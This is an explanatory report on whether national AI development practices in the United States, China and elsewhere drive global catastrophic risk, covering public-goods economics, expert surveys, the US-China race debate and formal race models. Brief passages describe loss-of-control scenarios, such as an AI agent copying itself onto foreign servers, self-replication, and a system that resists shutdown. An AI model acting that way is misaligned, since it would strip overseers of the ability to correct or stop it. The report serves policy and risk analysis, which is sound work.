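# How national AI development practices affect global catastrophic risk from advanced AI

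## What national AI practice means and how its effects could reach other countries

Companies in a handful of countries build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Governments disagree about what those companies must test, disclose or hold back, and the companies differ in what they try to build. Researchers who study catastrophic risk from AI want to know whether the goals and safety habits of developers in the United States, China or any other country change the chance of a disaster that would reach everyone. The answer depends partly on facts about models and companies and partly on how risks from several countries combine, which economists studied long before AI researchers did.

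### Global catastrophic risk and national practice

Global catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that does severe harm worldwide, up to human extinction. Since December 2022, the U.S. Code has defined it similarly, as the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization" globally, and has reserved "existential risk" for outcomes that would end in extinction. Its examples of threats include pandemics, nuclear war, and accidents with emerging technologies. Some researchers prefer a numerical threshold. *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, sets it at roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, according to a review by Baum (2009). No AI incident so far has come near either figure, so the evidence about AI and global catastrophe is necessarily indirect.

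National practice is what a country's AI developers typically build, test, publish and release, together with what the government requires of them. It includes capability priorities, which are the abilities that developers or governments put money and computing power into first, such as writing software, controlling robots or speeding up AI research itself. It also includes safety practices, which are the tests, safeguards, disclosures and release decisions that apply to whatever developers build. A country could invest heavily in AI that finds security holes and test it carefully, or build nothing more ambitious than office assistants and hardly test them, so looking at only one part would give a poor idea of the danger to people in other countries.

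Research on AI safety and research on AI capabilities can overlap. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) describes a "safety-capability paradox" in which better tools for understanding how a model works internally help the people who oversee it, but may also help its developer build riskier applications.

It can also be hard to tell which AI practices are national. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 44 American and Chinese documents from governments and companies, and warned that company papers do not fully represent a national position. They included company papers partly because large developers shape policy through hearings and standards bodies. Companies can also span countries. Google DeepMind, a leading developer, has its headquarters in London but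 belongs to an American group.

### Who builds frontier models at the end of 2026

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Nearly all frontier models come from the United States and China. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American frontier companies with a changing group of dozens in China. In November 2026, OpenAI and Google in the United States and Alibaba, Zhipu and Baidu in China all released new models, according to *综述丨模型迭代注重效能 应用治理同步推进* (2026), a monthly review by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models trail American ones and that the gap could grow to as much as nine months.

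France comes closest to the two leading countries, the United States and China. Independent tests rank Large 4, from the French company Mistral, as the best model from outside those two countries, but Downing (2026) notes in *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* that four Chinese companies have freely downloadable models that score higher. South Korea ranks third by a looser measure, the number of "notable" models in 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 50 for the United States, 30 for China and 5 for South Korea.

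### Five routes across a border

**Loss of control** is a situation in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop or correct them. For example, a developer could give an AI agent wide access to its servers and monitor it poorly, and the agent could copy itself onto rented machines in three other countries whose authorities do not know it exists. Nobody has seen this happen on a catastrophic scale, and *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), calls uncontrolled AI the most debated of the four dangers it lists. Still, scientists from China and the West who met in Beijing included autonomous replication among their "red lines" for AI, according to Siddiqui and colleagues.

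**Misuse by attackers abroad** can cause harm even when a model works as designed. Someone in another country can use a capable model to attack a target, and weak safeguards at the developer make that easier. FAS and FLI's *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), a briefing book for American policymakers, lists the dangers as large-scale cyberattacks and the spread of chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons. In a small example from November 2026, the College Board, which runs a US university entrance test, confirmed a break-in to one of its systems. Early findings suggest the attackers used ARTEX, an open-source AI tool that hackers had been using against American companies and agencies since August. The case illustrates how attackers can use a freely available tool, but it doesn't establish that anything crossed a border, because Xinhua gives no nationality for the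 tool's makers or the attackers.

**Diffusion of unsafe models** is the spread of a flawed system into other people's products. It happens most easily with open-weight models because anyone can download, run and alter their trained parameters, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A European firm that wants the strongest model it can run on its own machines has a reason to choose a Chinese one, given Mistral's lower scores, and would inherit any flaws the original developer failed to fix. Unsafe models could also spread from Western countries. *The West's open-source AI race kicks into high gear* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that several Western firms released open models within a single week.

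**Race pressure** is the incentive to cut safety work or move faster because a rival might get ahead. In 2025, US Vice-President JD Vance said, "The AI future will not be won by hand-wringing about safety", and in November 2026 President Vladimir Putin said that Russia must update its national strategies to gain a leading position in AI. Such speeches show the political mood, but it is harder to establish whether developers skip tests as a result, though theorists have built formal models of when they would.

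**War between states** could begin or escalate because of military AI. Garcia (2025), in *AI in military decision-making*, considers the use of AI in nuclear command, control and communications the most serious long-term risk in this area. A false alarm from one nuclear power's AI-assisted warning system could lead to deaths in countries with no AI industry. The United States and China have agreed that AI should not control decisions about nuclear weapons.

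These routes overlap, so adding them up as five separate hazards would count some harm twice. Diffusion and race pressure contribute to catastrophe indirectly, by making loss of control, misuse or war more likely elsewhere, so part of one country's effect on the world is counted in another country's risk.

### How national efforts combine

Protection from a worldwide AI disaster is what economists call a public good. Nobody can exclude a country from it, and one country's benefit doesn't reduce what is left for others. Countries tend to supply too little of such goods because each can benefit from what others provide, and no world government exists to tax them or compel them to contribute. The size of the shortfall depends on how their contributions combine.

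Economists had traditionally assumed that contributions to a public good add up. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) described two alternatives, a weakest-link rule under which the total equals the smallest contribution anyone makes and a best-shot rule under which it equals the largest. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates all three rules with a city's defences. The strength of a wall may depend on the combined work of its builders. If the wall varies in height, whether the city holds depends on the wall's lowest point. If the city has several walls, only the highest one matters.

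The economist Scott Barrett gave international examples of three kinds of public good in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). Cuts in greenhouse gas emissions add up wherever they take place. Eradicating a disease is a weakest-link problem, because the whole effort fails if one country doesn't eliminate the disease. The polio vaccines were a best-shot good, because researchers developed them in the United States with private American money and the whole world uses them.

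Invented numbers make the differences easier to see. Suppose that three countries, A, B and C, have frontier developers. Over some period, developers in A and in B each have a 1 percent chance of causing a global catastrophe, and those in C have a 4 percent chance. Suppose also that the risks are independent, so that a disaster starting in one country is neither more nor less likely if one starts in another. The world escapes only if all three countries avoid disaster, and the chance of that is

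0.99 × 0.99 × 0.96 ≈ 0.941

which leaves a combined risk of about 5.9 percent. If C brings its own risk down to 1 percent, the combined risk falls to 1 − 0.99³, or about 3.0 percent. If A eliminates its risk altogether and C changes nothing, the world is still at about 5.0 percent.

The other two rules give different results for the same invented figures. The world's risk equals the worst country's risk under a strict weakest-link rule and the best country's under a strict best-shot rule.

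| How national efforts combine | World risk at the start | C goes from 4% to 1% | A goes from 1% to 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent risks add up | 5.9% | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| Weakest link | 4% | 1% | 4% |
| Best shot | 1% | 1% | 0% |

The assumption of independence has a limited effect on the combined risk, which stays between 4 and 6 percent as long as the three national risks don't change. It would be 4 percent if disasters in A and B could happen only in circumstances that also produced one in C, perhaps because all three used the same flawed technique. It would be 6 percent if no two disasters could ever coincide. Race pressure and diffusion are troublesome because they change the national risks themselves. If haste in C raised the risks in A and B from 1 percent to 2 percent each, the combined risk, again assuming independence, would rise to about 7.8 percent. C's own 4 percent would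 then understate its effect, because it leaves out the risk C added in A and B.

Countries also have different incentives to contribute under each rule. Hirshleifer showed that undersupply tends to be milder under the weakest-link rule than under simple addition, and worse under best shot. Under the weakest-link rule, no country can rely on a stronger one to make up for its own shortfall, while under best shot, a country that expects another to find the cure can do less itself. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested these predictions in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, and the results strongly supported them.

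Varian's version of the argument is less reassuring for any part of AI safety that works like a chain. Each party gains nothing by exceeding the lowest effort, so reliability settles no higher than the level that suits whoever has least to gain relative to the cost. A government that thinks AI catastrophe far-fetched would in effect set the standard for everyone. If costs vary between parties, the chain also becomes less reliable as more parties join, which would be a problem if many more countries reached the frontier. Barrett expected a similar problem in defence against bioterrorism, with each country likely to spend less on prevention and more on limiting the damage because it receives only a fraction of the worldwide benefit of prevention and cannot count on the others.

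No single rule fits AI as a whole. Blomquist and colleagues place shared standards for safety assessment under combined effort, basic safety capacity wherever anyone develops or deploys AI under weakest link, and a breakthrough in proving that systems behave as intended under best shot. AI Impacts (2016), a blog article that applied Barrett's scheme to AI far more capable than people, also placed the technical problem of controlling such systems under best shot. It placed avoiding a race under mutual restraint, another of Barrett's categories, which covers goods that depend on countries *not* doing something.

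The best-shot label is probably too optimistic if it suggests that one laboratory's discovery would make everyone safe. One country could produce polio vaccines, but eradicating the disease requires every country to use them. Similarly, a method for keeping AI under control would protect the world only if developers elsewhere could obtain it, could afford it and chose to use it. Its inventors might keep it secret if it also made models more capable. The label would fit fully only if one country's success could protect people from failures elsewhere, for instance through defences that stop a cyberattack whichever model launched it.

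### Worldwide effects and national differences

People who discuss national AI practice often conflate the claim that a country's practice has worldwide effects with the claim that differences between countries explain much of the risk.

The claim that AI risks cross borders has wide support. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) opens by quoting the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which both the United States and China signed and which describes many AI risks as "inherently international in nature". Blomquist and colleagues write that most risks may start in a handful of countries while the consequences fall on everyone. Neither statement addresses whether one of those countries is more dangerous than another.

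Countries can endanger one another even when national differences explain none of the risk. If the invented countries A, B and C each have a risk of 2 percent, the combined risk is 1 − 0.98³, which is again about 5.9 percent. In the earlier example, the world could halve its risk by bringing C into line with A and B. Here all three countries have the same risk, so the combined risk falls only if at least one of them does better than the common standard.

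National differences can also be large without mattering much to the rest of the world. Two countries' developers may publish very different amounts about their safety work yet run similar risks. Where dozens of companies compete, developers' caution may vary more within a country than between countries, and a developer's nationality is then a weak predictor of how careful it is.

The two claims need different evidence. An incident that starts with a model in one country and injures people in another supports the first claim. Supporting the second requires comparing developers or models from several countries under the same conditions, plus some reason to think that a gap in the results corresponds to a gap in catastrophic risk. The claims also justify different policies. The first claim alone is a reason to want common rules for every frontier developer, but pressure on one particular country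 makes sense as a way to reduce global risk only if the second claim is true of that country.

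## Why some experts blame national practice for global risk, and why others disagree

Experts in the United States and China have warned of catastrophe from AI in similar terms. They have said much less about whether one country's practice makes catastrophe more likely, and the main surveys of AI researchers did not ask about this. Readers have to infer the experts' views from statements made for other purposes.

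### What experts have said and how researchers collected it

Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, compiled public statements by officials, senior academics and company experts in the US and China. For the Chinese statements, they first searched for the usual Chinese term for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, then used the results to choose further terms such as "existential risk". Computer scientists at Peking University had written that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, would by default be catastrophic. A Chinese standards committee had told companies to be wary of models that could deceive people or copy themselves. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had given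 the US Senate similar warnings.

Wasil and Durgin included only statements that acknowledged extreme risks and did not try to be comprehensive. Their collection is good evidence that the worry exists in both countries, but it doesn't show how common the worry is. It might look much the same whether 5 percent or 95 percent of Chinese experts were worried.

Readers also have to decide how far to trust public statements from China, where prominent people rarely contradict the Communist Party. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three leading scientists, considers it unlikely that the scientists talk about safety mainly to reassure foreigners. Most of the remarks it quotes come from Chinese-language platforms, and many from events in China that weren't promoted abroad. The essay acknowledges that some experts may talk about safety to look far-sighted.

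Siddiqui and colleagues used a stricter method. They extracted 430 passages from 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, collected in April 2024, and graded how far the two countries agreed on each topic. Agreement was strong on two risks, unreliable systems and users being told too little about them. It was only moderate on dangerous capabilities, the category closest to global catastrophe. American documents discussed self-replication and escape from human control far more often than Chinese ones. A Chinese draft safety standard mentioned AI's use in making chemical or biological weapons, but a later draft dropped the reference.

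Some experts from the two countries have also signed the same texts. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) lists four meetings between 2023 and 2025, in Oxford, Beijing, Venice and Shanghai, in *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* names Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto among the signatories. Both have won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The 2023 statement called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. According to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, the Venice group wanted developers to show their own country's authorities that their systems would not cross agreed red lines, and suggested that countries could make market access depend on compliance. These proposals assume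 that national authorities can change the risk, but they do not call any one country more dangerous than another.

More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser for it. The report synthesizes the scientific evidence, so it does not count how many experts hold each view.

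*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey to which the team invited 99,516 researchers who had written AI papers in June and July 2024. They analysed 4,260 responses, and 3,718 people answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team classed 10.6 percent of these answers as malicious use, 9.9 percent as misuse, 4.0 percent as alignment and control, 3.4 percent as existential risk, and 0.2 percent, or about seven answers, as geopolitics.

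O'Donovan and colleagues think the 3.4 percent shows that extinction gets too much attention in public debate. The figure measures what researchers put first, not what they consider possible. Someone who sees a one-in-twenty chance of extinction may still worry most about fraud. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers in 2023 to estimate probabilities. Half gave at least a 5 percent chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, adds that 38 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform people at every task.

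The wording of that survey is controversial. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought many questions assumed an existential threat. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, defended its methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025). She wrote there that the results of a 2024 round were "coming soon". Researchers answered the 2023 and 2024 questions well before the models of 2026, so their answers may not reflect what they think now.

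Neither team reports asking about national practice. O'Donovan and colleagues also review three other recent surveys, of 475, 1,013 and 2,352 people, and mention no such question. To measure opinion on this directly, researchers would need to ask how much the chance of a global catastrophe would change if developers in one country adopted another's rules for testing and release. They would also need more Chinese respondents. Of the people who told O'Donovan and colleagues where they worked, only 8 percent, about 300, named China, and all of those answered in English.

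### The argument in five steps

The case for blaming national practice comes in pieces, from people who disagree about much else. Assembled, it runs like this:

1. Some developers may build AI systems able to cause a global catastrophe. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, defend this step by way of the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intended. Training rewards a system for what it does and leaves its reasons largely unknown, so it may behave differently once people put it to use. It could do great harm without any hostility, for example by consuming resources that people need.
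2. The harm would cross borders. The American and Chinese governments accepted this in the Bletchley Declaration, and the IDAIS scientists accept it too.
3. Developers' practice changes the odds. Rendall and colleagues argue that it is faster and easier to build AGI without regard for safety, which means that a hurried developer has something to gain by skipping precautions. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), likens frontier models to aircraft. He wants outside testers to check them for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and wants the government to be able to block any that fail.
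4. Practice differs between countries for national reasons. This is the view of Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition between the United States and China. The company argues that the political system in which the most advanced AI appears will shape the rules for building and using it. It adds that safety practice at Chinese developers is not on a par with that of American ones, noting that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any results from safety tests as of 2025.
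5. So national practice drives global risk.

The first four steps support only the conclusion that national practice contributes something to global risk, which is weaker than the fifth step. How much it contributes depends on the size of the effects in steps 3 and 4. Suppose that moving from the worst practice to the best would cut a developer's chance of causing a catastrophe from 4 percent to 1 percent. If the average practice in two countries differs by only a tenth of that distance, national practice accounts for a difference of just 0.3 percentage points, even though a developer's own practice matters a great deal.

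Some of the people most worried about advanced AI may also doubt step 3. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* treats the race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, as a collective action problem that only coordination among all relevant companies and governments could solve. If nobody knows how to control such a system, a careful developer may run nearly the same risk as a careless one, and the practice that matters would be the decision to build it.

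Step 4 has the thinnest support, and several of the objections below are aimed at it.

### Keeping a lead or avoiding a race

People who accept most of these steps still draw opposite conclusions about what the United States should do. Anthropic wants it to widen its lead, and describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States has tightened chip export controls and curbed distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic expects that a race this close would lead companies to release models sooner and test them less, and governments to delay regulation for fear of falling behind. It also thinks safety talks with China would go better if the United States were clearly ahead.

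Anthropic sells models in competition with the Chinese companies it wants to restrict. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* notes that Anthropic's paper came out on 14 May 2026, during President Trump's visit to China and while Congress was debating chip exports. Anthropic's interests and timing don't make its argument wrong, but they are a reason to look for support from people with less at stake.

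Rendall and colleagues think that trying to win such a race would be dangerous in three ways. The United States could lose. The race could also set off a war by encouraging states to automate nuclear decisions and by leaving each side unsure of the other's strength and afraid of falling behind. Finally, racing could lead to a loss of control over AI, because it would take time and money away from safety research, encourage secrecy and make it harder for the two countries to work together. If several developers disagree about what is safe, the least cautious one may decide for everybody.

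Amodei's own essay helps show why a large lead might alarm a rival. He writes that a country three years behind in AI could resemble an army of medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. A government that expected to fall that far behind would have a motive to act before the gap opened. Rendall and colleagues observe that such fears have led states to start preventive wars. But they see reasons to doubt that this would happen with AI, since policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and both leading countries have nuclear weapons.

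Both camps agree that a close race is bad for safety, but they disagree about whether a lead would help, which depends partly on what the leader does with it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essays urged the United States to compete hard, suggested that it could "cash in" part of a lead by doing extra safety work. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes a government that cares about alignment, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration. Anthropic describes a lead as breathing room for democracies to set rules, but does not say how much of that time developers would spend on testing. In its favourable scenario, the American lead is still growing in 2028, which gives no indication that any developer has slowed down.

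Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University and a co-author of Siddiqui and colleagues' study, criticizes Anthropic's paper in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* (2026). He lists seven assumptions he considers unfounded. One is that an army can deploy a new AI capability within weeks. Ding's research on earlier general-purpose technologies found that they spread slowly, and electricity took decades to transform armed forces. Another is that China would be better than the United States at adopting AI if its models were nearly as good as American ones. Ding responds that Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. He is also not convinced that a large American lead would be safer, and warns that tighter chip controls would undermine the cooperation on safety that Anthropic says it wants.

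Ding's history is a strong counterargument to Anthropic's claims about military power, which depend on whole institutions changing how they work. But slow adoption would do little to reduce the risk of catastrophe from terrorism or loss of control. A terrorist group needs only one capable model and a few people who can use it, and a system that escapes its developer's control could cause harm without the economy reorganising first.

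Rendall and colleagues propose instead that the United States invest in safety research and give the results away, even to China. During the Cold War, it told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because a Soviet accident would have been a disaster for the United States too. The comparison is weaker for safety research that also makes models more capable.

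### Doubts about catastrophe itself

Some experts reject step 1, on which the rest of the argument depends. The political scientist James Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that people cannot currently conceive of. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that most AI researchers see AI as a "normal" technology and worry about how people will use it. Their respondents were more divided than this suggests, since 51 percent agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24 percent disagreed.

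Rendall and colleagues reply to Fearon that a threat can be hard to imagine and still be likely. People could hardly have conceived of viruses before modern medicine, yet biological warfare became a real danger. A second reply is that step 1 doesn't depend on superintelligence. A model that helped a small group make a dangerous pathogen would be enough, even if it were otherwise an ordinary product.

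The question of misuse would be settled if a controlled trial showed that people without training came much closer to producing such a pathogen with a model's help than without it. The question of loss of control would be settled if a system kept running and gaining resources after its developer had tried to shut it down. Failing to see either result would settle much less, because the next model might be more capable.

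### Companies and countries

Step 4 is weak if caution varies mostly between developers in the same country. Logogram's essay gives an example from China. Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on developing the largest models, but his institute has produced little safety research. Zhou Bowen's Shanghai AI Laboratory, by contrast, does some of China's best work on testing for dangerous capabilities. Amodei's call for binding tests suggests that he doesn't expect every American company to be careful by choice either.

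This matters for policy. In an invented example, country A has two developers whose chances of causing a catastrophe are 1 percent and 3 percent, and country B has two with chances of 2 percent and 4 percent. B is worse on average, and the combined risk is about 9.7 percent if the four are independent. That risk falls to 7.8 percent if B's developers match A's, but to 5.9 percent if the less careful developer in each country matches the more careful one, so a campaign against country B would miss the larger reduction.

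Defenders of step 4 can reply that a government influences all its companies at once. Ding concedes that one example gives this argument some support. China's rules on reporting software vulnerabilities might oblige even responsible AI companies there to tell the government about flaws their models find, though he adds that the rules are ambiguous. Comparing many developers with similarly capable models would settle whether nationality explains most of the differences in their practice, as step 4 requires, or explains little, in which case the blame belongs to particular companies.

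### Whether only the leader matters

Another objection is that national practices differ, but only those of the country with the most capable models matter. Those models reach each new danger first, so the world's safety depends on whoever builds them. Anthropic makes a similar but weaker claim when it writes that the outcome depends partly on where the most capable systems first appear.

Anthropic's paper also contains a reason to doubt this view. Anthropic considers Chinese developers to be behind, but warns that they often release capable models with open weights, which lets anyone remove the safeguards. A model that can help with an attack doesn't lose that ability when a better model comes out. Rendall and colleagues also cite a 2020 count of 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of those projects are likely to be near the frontier,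 so the count is better evidence that some developers are careless than that their projects are dangerous.

Incident records could settle this disagreement. If the most capable models of the moment cause almost all serious incidents, the leader's practice is what matters. If weaker models with fewer safeguards cause as many, followers deserve at least as much attention.

### Whether practices are converging

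The statements and documents described earlier might suggest that national differences are fading, since Chinese and American experts name the same dangers and some sign the same texts. Anthropic acknowledges that more people in China's AI companies and policy circles are worried about safety.

Anthropic replies that their concern has not yet produced safety practices to match. The documents are also weaker evidence of convergence than they look. Siddiqui and colleagues took 161 of their 189 American passages from the executive branch, many of them from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump rescinded after they finished their analysis. They expect continuity in some areas, such as chip controls and standards-setting, but some of the American policy they compared with China's is no longer in force.

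Scientists' views do not necessarily represent those of governments. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes consultations that drew more than 1,500 written submissions before an international meeting on AI. Most groups ranked safety first, but governments were the only group to put capacity-building first.

To test for convergence, researchers would have to follow one practice, such as checking for biological dangers before release, at the same companies over several generations of models. A shrinking gap between countries would support the objection. But if the gap shrank because the stricter country gave up its rules, the world would be more dangerous even though the countries no longer differed.

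### Time to prepare

If followers reach each dangerous capability months after the leader, other countries might use that time to protect themselves. In one encouraging example from Anthropic, the makers of the Firefox browser, with access to its model Claude Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in one month of 2026 than in all of 2025. Those bugs would no longer be there for a follower's model to find a few months later.

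The interval between leader and follower helps only where defenders can act quickly. Amodei thinks severe biological risks may be much harder to manage than cyber risks, because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders. The interval also does little to reduce the risk of loss of control unless the leader has learned how to prevent it and the follower adopts the method. Some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues expect espionage to wipe out any lead.

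The objection holds for a given danger if defenders regularly finish their work before a follower gains the relevant capability. But if a follower is nine months behind and hospitals take 18 months to repair the flaws in their software, the hospitals are exposed for nine months.

### Blame and the race

The last objection is that making the argument could itself increase the risk. In *A Costly Illusion of Control* (The Cairo Review, 2025), Paul Triolo argues that American efforts to contain China have blocked progress on international safety rules and raised the risk of war over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. He notes that in 2017 Amodei himself warned that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". Rendall and colleagues agree that talk of a race could start one. They do not think China is clearly racing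 towards superintelligence now, but say it may feel compelled to if Americans keep insisting that it already is.

Anthropic would answer that the competition is already under way, and that both Beijing and Washington have said so. It supports safety talks with Chinese experts and says its objection is to authoritarian government. Also, a true claim can still do harm when politicians repeat it, so Triolo's good reasons for using evidence about national practice carefully don't affect whether that evidence is correct. Critics can often avoid this harm by naming the practice they object to, such as releasing a model without testing it for biological dangers, and applying the same standard to every country.

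Whether blame feeds the race is hard to test, because Chinese companies might have sped up anyway. The best evidence would come from comparing developers that American restrictions hit hard with similar ones that they barely affected. If the first group then spent more on frontier models and cut back on safety testing, while the second carried on as before, the objection would have strong support.

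## What formal models say about rival countries that share a catastrophe

Much of the disagreement about national practice is about incentives, such as whether a close race makes developers cut safety work. Because there are no past AI catastrophes to study, economists, philosophers and political scientists have used equations to model these incentives and work out what rational rivals would do. The modellers chose the inputs themselves or took them from other people's judgments, so the probabilities and dates these models produce are scenario values, not estimates. The results are most useful for showing which assumptions lead to a race and which lead to restraint.

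### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the losers' precautions.

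A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward the rival. Enmity ranges from 0, where the team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it regards a rival's safe win as no better than a disaster.

How careful the winner can afford to be depends on the capability gap between the two best teams, Δ. Suppose that both teams know the gap is 0.2, and that enmity is 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the second team could overtake it by dropping just below 0.4. Winning that way would be worth almost 0.4 to the second team, and losing would be worth only 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so it would overtake. The leader therefore has to cut its own safety until overtaking no longer pays, which happens at 0.4. The second team would then have to drop to 0.2 to win, and would get 0.2 whether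 it won or lost. In general,

winner's safety = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

and in this case the chance of disaster is 60 percent.

The winner would be completely safe if the gap grew to 0.5 or if enmity fell to 0.2. This gives some support both to Anthropic's case for a wider lead and to the case for reducing hostility. But a policy could change both at once. If export controls doubled the gap to 0.4 but also raised enmity to 1, the winner's safety would stay at 0.4.

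In this example, the leader's caution depends on how close its rival is and how hostile they are to each other, not on its temperament. If real developers behaved this way, weak safety practices in a country would be poor evidence that people there care less about safety, and the same developers might do no better elsewhere.

Sharing the prize has the same effect as reducing enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extended the model to firms that promise to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. If the winner pledges half the prize to causes that every firm values as highly as its own profits, enmity in the example falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and the winner's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.8. But the promise has to be believable. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winning firm might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against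 it, and it would be even harder to make a winning state keep its promise.

### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can be dangerous. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams whose capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1:

| What each team knows | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 50% | 0% |
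| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Both capabilities | 67% | 42% |

In both columns, teams are safest when they know neither their own capability nor their rival's. A team without this information has to choose one safety level for every situation, whereas teams that learn they are almost level cut their precautions to almost nothing. At the lower level of enmity, teams that know both capabilities are safer than teams that know only their own, because they can also learn that the gap is too wide to make racing worthwhile.

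*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models the same trade-off for states adopting a dangerous military technology. Races in the model are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that a small lead in performance raises the chance of victory by more. Learning a rival's capability makes states compete less if they are far apart and more if they are close. Public test scores for American and Chinese models could therefore make either country more or less careful, depending on the gap they reveal.

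Secrecy looks worse when rivals choose repeatedly. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) summarises work by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh on two firms that repeatedly decide how fast to advance. In that work, hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. This is consistent with the earlier result because Armstrong's teams choose once and have no agreement to keep, whereas firms that hold back for years need some way of seeing that their rival is doing the same.

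The country that is behind also won't necessarily be the reckless one. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, an analysis of when states deploy technologies before learning to make them safe, if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the lagging state isn't very capable, that state holds back a risky technology until it has caught up.

### Counting only part of the danger

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a race between three AI companies in one country, month by month. The race starts when AI can do the work of machine-learning engineers and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe, such as a loss of control, would wipe out what all three companies have at stake. The danger rises as AI becomes more capable and as it improves faster, and falls as safety research accumulates. If the companies slow down, they therefore know more about safety when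 they reach each new level of capability, but they also spend more months at each level.

Each company decides how much of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. Gan calculates how much danger an extra month of delay would have to remove before a company would accept it:

- Under a common rule that maximises the companies' joint payoff, the month has to remove 0.25 percentage points of cumulative danger. This is simply the monthly rate at which the companies discount later profits.
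- If the companies decide separately but get no prize for arriving early, the figure is 0.75. Each bears the whole cost of its own delay but counts only a third of the danger that its speed adds.
- If arriving early also improves the odds of winning a commercial prize, the figure is about 8.3. The contest adds 7.5 points to the 0.75.

The companies in the last case race, putting half of their computing power into capability research. They finish in 18 months and run a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. Under the common rule on speed, they would put only 0.06 percent into that research, take 69 months and run a risk of about 6 percent. If every company also had to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 percent, the risk would fall to 4.1 percent. Without the speed rule, the same safety requirement leaves a risk of 53.6 percent, because the companies respond by racing harder.

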